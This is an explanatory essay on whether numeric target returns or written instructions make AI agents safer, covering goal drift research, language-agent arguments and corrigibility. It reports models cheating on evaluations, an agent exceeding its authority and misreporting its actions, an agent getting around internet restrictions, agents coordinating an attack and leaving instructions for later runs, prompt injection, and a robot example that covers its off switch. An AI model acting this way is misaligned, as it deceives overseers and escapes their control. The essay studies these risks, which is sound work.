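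Nobody has shown that this happened at OpenAI, and METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether they can trace the misbehaviour to specific reinforcement-learning runs.

Rewarding each agent for its own score wouldn't explain all of the agents' behavior either, because some gave up their remaining chance of passing to collect information for the others. Several of those agents, though, already thought that chance was close to zero.

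### Cases with no settled cause

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR counts such attempts:

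| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not reported |

METR considers none of these figures robust. A scorer that counted cheats as solutions would give the model a time horizon more than 20 times as long as the standard method does. If developers used such a scorer to label data for a return-conditioned model, it would label the cheating runs as perfect results.

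METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model uses strategies that the task disallows or exploits bugs in the evaluation environment. The text was clear in the first case, but a task description may not mention exploiting bugs. METR doesn't report how many attempts were of each kind. It believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also influence how often a model cheats, so gaps in the text may explain part of the result.

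The reports on GPT-6.1 Astra leave even more questions unanswered. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. The press accounts draw on a *Wall Street Journal* report and don't give the instructions the model received, so readers can't tell whether it broke clear limits or guessed badly where its instructions were incomplete.

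Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Training that rewards an agent for pushing past obstacles might also make it exceed its authority. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it remains difficult to balance persistence with staying within those limits.

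OpenAI had not established the cause when it announced the decision. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company plans to investigate and to use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. That training would change the model's weights, not the wording of its goals. OpenAI has also found more than 50 cases in which agents posted ChatGPT users' images on photo-sharing websites. There is no public account of those agents' instructions either.

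The ranking of two models can depend on the test. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack through third-party software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because these percentages count completed attacks, part of the gap may reflect GPT-6 Astra's greater skill rather than a greater readiness to break rules. OpenAI, however, found GPT-6 Astra better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, quotes another OpenAI result in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

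### Text that an agent finds along the way

A language model receives both its instructions and much of what it observes as text, so it can mistake one for the other. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the agent to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions ask participants to submit results publicly on GitHub. The agent spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its internet access, then posted its results on GitHub.

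OpenAI's instruction was clear, since "only" ruled out a public post. Earlier models, which were less persistent, had found no way around the restrictions and had given up on the public submission. This suggests that they had also tried to follow the contest's text. If so, they had the same confusion as the new model, which posted publicly because it was more persistent.

In the Hugging Face incident, much of the text came from other agents, which sent one another requests and assignments. METR thinks the recipients may have taken these for instructions. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR did not investigate whether this was the cause. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour as a reason. One agent wrote "We should obey collective" when it was under pressure to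 risk its own run for an experiment.

Messages from other agents could also stop an agent from doing something. One agent asked the group whether it should email a researcher to request access to a dataset. Another objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access, and the first agent dropped the idea.

In AISI's July test, an agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, according to AISI, as quoted by SecurityWeek. Agents in later runs found the instructions and used what the first agent had left behind.

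Attackers can plant such text, a method called prompt injection. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to it than GPT-5.6 Sol.

A target return largely avoids this risk. In a Decision Transformer, the number has its own input, and after the user sets it, only the software changes it, by subtracting rewards. If someone left a note in the storeroom that said "bring the blue parcel instead", the delivery robot's camera would pick it up as just another part of the scene. Designers lose this protection if they write the target into a longer text, as in the Text-Guided Decision Transformer, because other text can then contradict it.

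The target return can still change for the wrong reason if someone tampers with the reward measurement. Suppose the robot has a target of 8 and the door sensor registers a delivery that never happened. The software lowers the target to 4, and the robot stops after one parcel instead of two.

### Goals that weaken over long runs

OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training a model to remember them kept it within its limits for longer. Researchers call an agent's departure from its assigned goal over time "goal drift".

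Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how far an agent drifted from its assigned goal in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives at the start, told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. The agent then received news articles and emails containing arguments for the other goal, but no direct instruction to switch. The researchers compared how much of its budget the agent invested in line with its assigned goal under this pressure and without it, and scored drift from 0 (none) to 1 (the most).

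All four models tested, from the Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o families, drifted to some extent. When the prompt simply stated the goal, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Drift fell significantly when the prompt also called this the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other goal completely. These additions both emphasised the goal and settled a trade-off that the shorter prompt had left open, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of emphasis from that of clarity.

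Less than a year later, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put newer models under the same pressure in *Inherited Goal Drift* and found almost no drift over 30 steps, except in the older GPT-4o-mini. They then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

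Their measure of drift at step $t$ is

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

where $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that fit the goal, $B_{\text{other}}$ the money in stocks that don't, and $B_{\text{total}}$ the whole budget. An agent that invests nothing scores 0.5, so caution can look like drift. In one comparison, the researchers left out the explicit requirement to use the entire budget, including stocks that the agent already held. GPT-5-mini then had trouble keeping to the goal, although it did so consistently with the requirement in place. Most other models changed little. Some of what looks like drift can therefore come from a gap in the text.

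Other results are harder to attribute to the wording. In one experiment, the agent's prompt set the goal of minimising emissions at first and then maximising profits. When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after the switch, most of them recognised the new goal and put new money into profitable stocks. But they kept the old low-emission stocks, despite an explicit instruction to use the whole budget.

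Another test replaced the goal in the system prompt partway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch to the new goal, while the version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched. How readily a model obeyed the system prompt over a contradictory user message poorly predicted whether it would drift. Qwen3-235B ranked third on this measure, behind the two GPT-5 models, yet it drifted in several of the other experiments.

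An agent given a numeric target can drift too. Arike and colleagues link drift to models' growing tendency to continue patterns as the record of a run gets longer, and a Decision Transformer can also continue the pattern of its recent moves, whatever the target. However, the software supplies an updated return-to-go at every step, so the network never has to look far back to find its goal. A text instruction given at the start of a long run gets further away with each step unless the developers repeat it. Repeating the goal doesn't help if the network has learned to ignore it, as the Decision Transformer apparently did on HalfCheetah's medium data.

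## Arguments about which input makes a safer system

The hope that written goals would make AI safer predates the agents of 2026. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) make the case in detail in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. The two philosophers want to reduce the chance that people lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they think of as an agent that can make and carry out complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals.

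A language agent, in their sense, is a language model combined with a program and some text files. The program records the agent's observations, beliefs and goals as ordinary sentences and passes the relevant ones to the model. The model writes a plan, which the program stores and carries out. Characters in Smallville, a simulated town, worked this way. One of them started the day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it asking his neighbours for votes.

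### The case for goals in language

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents help with three problems. One is reward misspecification, where the reward function fails to capture what the designers want. Researchers who wanted a red Lego brick on top of a blue one rewarded their agent for the height of the red brick's underside, and the agent learned to flip the brick over. A language agent would get the instruction "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and a model like GPT-4 recognizes that flipping a brick doesn't achieve this.

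In goal misgeneralization, the reward function may be correct, but the agent learns a different goal that happened to earn reward in training. One agent learned to open chests in levels with many chests and few keys. In levels with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need. A language agent that has learned what keys are for should stop collecting them once it has enough.

The third problem the paper describes is that people can't easily tell why neural networks, including the Decision Transformer, act as they do. With a language agent, people can read the goal and the plan, and software can block dangerous plans before the agent acts.

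To estimate the effect on the risk of catastrophe, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from figures by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Each probability below assumes that AGI exists and that the rows above it are true:

| Step | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that doesn't seek power is much harder to build than AGI that does | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some AGI systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
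| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | about 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

All the reductions depend on the premise that the stored text governs what the agent does. If that is false, all the estimates go back up. If the premise has an 80% chance of being true, the total risk even with the large reductions is about $0.8 \times 0.05\% + 0.2 \times 9.9\% \approx 2\%$, or 40 times the table's 0.05%.

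### Choosing a goal from what a model already knows

Some alignment researchers make the related argument that a network should first learn about the world, by any method, and then have one of its existing concepts selected as its goal. Reinforcement learning has to build up a goal from rewarded examples, and the network may learn the wrong feature of those examples. The simplest way to select an existing concept is to name it. For example, a network that has read about slippery floors doesn't need thousands of rewarded trials to learn what "avoid the wet floor" means.

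For a natural-language instruction to give an agent the goal its user intends, the network's concept has to match the user's, even in unfamiliar situations. The words have to pick out that concept, and the concept has to control the agent's actions. Supporters of the approach acknowledge that further training can change what a concept means to the network, and that adding reinforcement learning brings back that method's problems. Developers of current agents do add it, so the behaviour of those agents doesn't test the proposal in isolation.

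The evidence suggests that control over actions is often the weak point. When a robot in *RoboSemanticBench* wrote out its reasoning and then picked up the wrong block, the reasoning usually named the right one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could paraphrase the rule they were breaking.

The Lego argument has the same gap, because it infers what a model will do from what it knows. *FAQ*, by the pseudonymous AI safety writer porby, concedes in a footnote that a model can produce text that reflects an understanding without using that understanding in practice. It adds that fine-tuning had worked surprisingly well at getting models to use what they understand, but its examples are GPT-4 and Claude 2.

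Reward misspecification can also return through the language model's training. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that models trained on human approval tend to tell users what they want to hear. An agent can therefore have a goal in plain English even though a flawed reward shaped how the model responds to English. In another of their examples, a boat in a racing game was rewarded for hitting targets along the course, and it circled in a lagoon to hit the same ones repeatedly. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected the instruction "Try to win the race" to prevent this. But the agents on ExploitGym had written instructions and still tried to fool their scorer, though the cause is unknown.

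### Whether people can rely on the text

Words in an agent's files don't always have their ordinary meaning. A programmer could make an agent store the opposite of each task and reverse it before acting. The file would then read "Do not write a poem" while the agent wrote one. Defenders of language agents reply that people can still understand the text if they can use the agent's architecture to translate it, as they can here by reading the program code.

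This reply works when the distortion is in code that people can read. If it is in the network's weights, recovering the translation means interpreting the network, which readable goals were supposed to make unnecessary. A translation can also be useless for control. OpenVLA-OFT treated many different sentences as "do the usual task in this scene", so someone who knew this could predict the robot's behaviour but couldn't use those sentences to change it.

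Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider whether the language model might have goals of its own and write plans that secretly serve them. They think this is unlikely because the model receives no information that its text drives an agent. Its weights also stay fixed while the agent runs, so it would have to store any long-term plan in the memory files, where people could read it.

The first of these reasons no longer applies to many agents. Developers now train models to act as agents, and the models write about their tools, their scorers and other agents. The second reason is still mostly sound, but an agent with internet access can also store information elsewhere, as one did on GitHub in AISI's test. Those notes were public, but an overseer who checked only the agent's own files would have missed them.

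Readable reasoning helped METR's investigators understand the Hugging Face attack afterwards. To prevent such actions, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a model like GPT-4 could grade each plan for danger and stop the agent if the plan is too dangerous. They also suggest acting only when, for example, ten copies of the model recommend the same plan. If each copy had an independent 30% chance of recommending a dangerous plan, all ten would recommend one in only about 6 cases in a million. But copies of a model share the same weaknesses, and hundreds of agents joined the Hugging Face attack, so requiring copies to agree may provide much less protection than it would if their choices were independent.

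### Malicious users

An agent that reliably follows instructions also follows a malicious user's instructions. Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, accepts that language agents are easier to align but argues that this probably makes them more dangerous overall, because they are also easier to misuse.

In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini replies that Yum should compare a world that uses language agents with one in which AI research continues without them. Some of the harms on Yum's list, such as wider surveillance, depend on advances that would happen in both worlds. The list also leaves out a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, the risk that language agents were meant to reduce. Yum argues that misaligned systems are often harmless, citing examples such as translation software that garbles a name. Kirk-Giannini answers that the concern is about capable agents that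 do unintended things competently.

The disagreement is over how much language agents lower the risk of losing control and how much they raise the risk of misuse. On the modest estimates in the table, they lower the risk of losing control by 8 percentage points. To outweigh this benefit, they would have to raise the risk of an equally bad misuse catastrophe by more than 8 points. If the original risk of losing control were only 1%, an increase of less than one point would be enough.

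*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) considers misalignment and misuse to be severe risks that are in tension, but argues that some approaches to alignment could, in principle, avoid increasing misuse. In the comments on *FAQ*, porby puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 30% and attributes 75–80% of that to misuse.

A target return gives a malicious user fewer options than a natural-language instruction does. The delivery robot's user can request between 0 and 12 points but can't tell the robot to block the fire exit with parcels. The user may still be able to request harm if the reward function penalises it. For example, if the robot lost 4 points for breaking a parcel and the training data included breakages, the user could request a breakage by setting a target of −4.

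### The case for a number

A target return also has advantages when the user means well. It needs no interpreter, and the user can ask for a moderate result. If the target return has its own input, text that the agent finds during a task can't easily change it.

Requesting a common return limits even harms that the reward function doesn't measure. Suppose the model imitates its data perfectly in a deterministic environment with a fixed starting layout. With target $g$, it then reproduces the recorded trajectories that earned $g$, in their original proportions. Let $c(\tau) \ge 0$ be any such harm, $R(\tau)$ the return and $\beta(\tau)$ the probability of the trajectory in the data. Then

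$$\mathbb{E}[c \mid g] = \frac{\sum_{\tau:\,R(\tau)=g} \beta(\tau)\,c(\tau)}{P_\beta(g)} \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_\beta[c]}{P_\beta(g)}$$

If the robot knocked over a shelf in one recorded episode out of 1,000 and earned 8 points in 20% of episodes, then with a target of 8 it will knock over a shelf in at most one run out of 200. If only one episode in 1,000 earned 8 points, the bound is 1, so the robot could knock over a shelf in every run.

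The same inequality holds for a sentence that an annotator wrote afterwards, with the frequency of the sentence in place of $P_\beta(g)$, so the protection comes from requesting something common. This is easier to check with a target return, because the designers can count how often each return occurs in the data, while a user can easily type a sentence that no annotator wrote.

### Agents that aim at a set level

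SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig, designs agents that don't maximise anything about the state of the world. In *Aspiration-based designs*, Jacobs, Heitzig and colleagues (2024) doubt that anyone can write an objective function that is safe to maximise. People have never agreed on a full set of values, and even a good formula might be too complex to compute or verify. The project instead uses "aspirations", which are constraints on what should happen. The Decision Transformer is the closest existing design the researchers know of.

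Their agents plan with a model of the world. Before each action, the agent estimates which results are still possible after each option and adjusts its aspiration accordingly. It then chooses at random among options that look fairly safe. *Formal framework, basic algorithm* (Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, 2024) starts with the simplest case, in which the average of some quantity should equal a target. It proves a performance guarantee for the algorithm if the target is feasible.

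In the storeroom, the robot's target may need to change before any reward arrives. Suppose a blocked aisle cuts off two of the three parcels in half of all episodes, and the robot discovers this only after setting off. It can earn up to 12 points if the aisle is clear and up to 4 if it isn't, so its average can be anywhere from 0 to 8. The user wants an average of 6, three quarters of the way up that range. One way to achieve this is to aim three quarters of the way up whichever range the robot finds. That means an average of 9 when the aisle is clear and 3 when it is blocked, and $(9+3)/2 = 6$. The Decision Transformer's rule only subtracts rewards already received, so the target would stay at 6 in both cases. The robot would then average at most 5, because it would aim for 6 when the aisle is clear but could earn no more than 4 when it is blocked.

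Many behaviours produce the same average return, and some may be dangerous. A robot can average 4 points by delivering one parcel every time or by delivering all three in every third episode. SatisfIA therefore adds general safety criteria, such as how much a plan changes the environment. The project later replaced the single target with an interval to leave more room for these criteria, and is extending the method to several quantities at once. In one example, a spaceship must be at a certain point in a week, with limits on its speed and on the uncertainty of its position. Constraints like these can express much more than a single return, but someone has to define each quantity.

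The project's arguments support moderate targets more than they support the Decision Transformer. Jacobs and colleagues require programmers to write the decision algorithm themselves, so that its properties are known in advance, which rules out using a single trained network as the policy. They also start by assuming that the agent has a good model of the world. In 2024 they had not yet reached clear conclusions.

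### Flaws that the user can't see

A moderate target doesn't help if the reward measures the wrong thing. In the Lego example, the reward depends on the height of the red brick's underside, and a user might request a return that corresponds to the height of one brick. The policy can earn that return by placing the red brick on a blue one of the same size or by flipping the red brick over. Lowering the target would only lower the requested height of the underside.

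In the boat race, a moderate target might work. If the data include people who raced properly, some scores may be common in their runs and rare in runs where the boat circled in the lagoon. But the user would need to know which scores those were, and couldn't tell from the number alone.

A user who gives instructions can at least add "the right way up" after seeing a flipped brick, though the user has to notice the problem and the model has to act on the correction. The user can't make that correction by setting a new target return.

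### What a replaceable goal changes

A user can replace either input without retraining the network. This could be a safety advantage if the network has no goals apart from the one it is given. *FAQ* calls such a system "goal agnostic". The system must have no preferences about the outside world that hold whatever its input is, and a random sample of its behaviour must have a negligible chance of being that of a dangerous optimiser that resists correction. A thermostat is trivially goal agnostic until someone sets a temperature. The delivery robot likewise stops being goal agnostic once the user enters a target return of 8 or an instruction.

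Being able to change a system's goal is not enough to make it safe. *FAQ* describes a hypothetical switch between a bot that does nothing and a bot that tries to cause the worst possible outcome. The combined system has no fixed goal, but a user who selects the second bot "probably" won't get the chance to switch back.

The argument for goal agnosticism relies on broad training data. A network that learns to predict both ordinary chess and antichess, where players try to lose their pieces, makes worse predictions if the aims of one game affect the moves it predicts in the other. Training corrects this, and the more varied the data, the fewer preferences can persist across all inputs. A return-conditioned model usually learns from data about one task, so it is more likely to keep tendencies that don't depend on the target. Joseph's small Decision Transformer, for example, avoided walls at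 every target. Large language models learn from far more varied text, but *FAQ* says that fine-tuning them into helpful assistants probably builds some values into the weights, so that those values no longer depend on the prompt.

*Using predictors in corrigible systems*, also by porby, argues that when a model pursues a goal under some input, this doesn't show that the model itself values the goal. *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* (2024) argues that agents that act by predicting what another agent would do, including Decision Transformers, won't resist certain kinds of shutdown, even if they perform well.

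The reweighting formula shows how far this holds for a target return. Suppose robots covered their off switch by accident in 1% of recorded episodes. They then earned 12 points 40% of the time, compared with 20% when the switch was uncovered, because staff turned off half of those robots early. With a target of 12, the robot covers its switch with probability

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.4}{0.01 \times 0.4 + 0.99 \times 0.2} \approx 2\%$$

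A robot that maximised its return would cover its switch every time. If the designers keep training the model on its own attempts, the odds that the robot covers its switch double each round, and after seven rounds it does so 56% of the time.

As with luck, the instruction "deliver all three parcels" has the same effect if annotators add it only to successful episodes. If demonstrators hear it before they act and the designers keep every episode, the figure stays at 1%.

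*FAQ* says that heavy reinforcement learning with rare, distant rewards increases risk, because such rewards don't determine which goals the model learns. It nevertheless predicted that this training would make models useless before it made them dangerous. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to build highly capable agents, some of which ignored clear limits, so it doesn't seem safe to rely on models becoming useless first.

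Changing the target return or instruction does not change the policy's weights. A return-conditioned model still links each number to behaviour that earned it under the old reward function. In a language-conditioned policy, the weights still determine how the policy interprets words. A new instruction can work around one misunderstanding, but the policy may still favour familiar tasks or exploit scorers whatever the instruction. The new input may also have little effect, as when Qwen3-235B kept pursuing its old goal after researchers replaced it in the system prompt.

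An agent that plans ahead may also have a reason to prevent the replacement, because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist changes to it (*Corrigibility Transformation*, 2026). Suppose the robot can earn 4 points for the red parcel, but a supervisor is about to ask for the blue one instead. If blocking the request carries a 1-point penalty, the robot's current goal gives it 3 points for blocking it and none for letting it through.

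The paper's remedy is to score each action by the reward it would bring if the agent could prevent updates at no cost. Letting the message through then scores 4 and blocking it scores 3, so the robot gains nothing by interfering. The agent also has to choose each action for that action's score alone, without trying to influence later actions. Agents using this method accepted changes in simple grid worlds, as did language models that were given the method in their prompts. A text goal can therefore include this protection directly, but a target return cannot, so designers would have to build it into the reward function or the decision rule.
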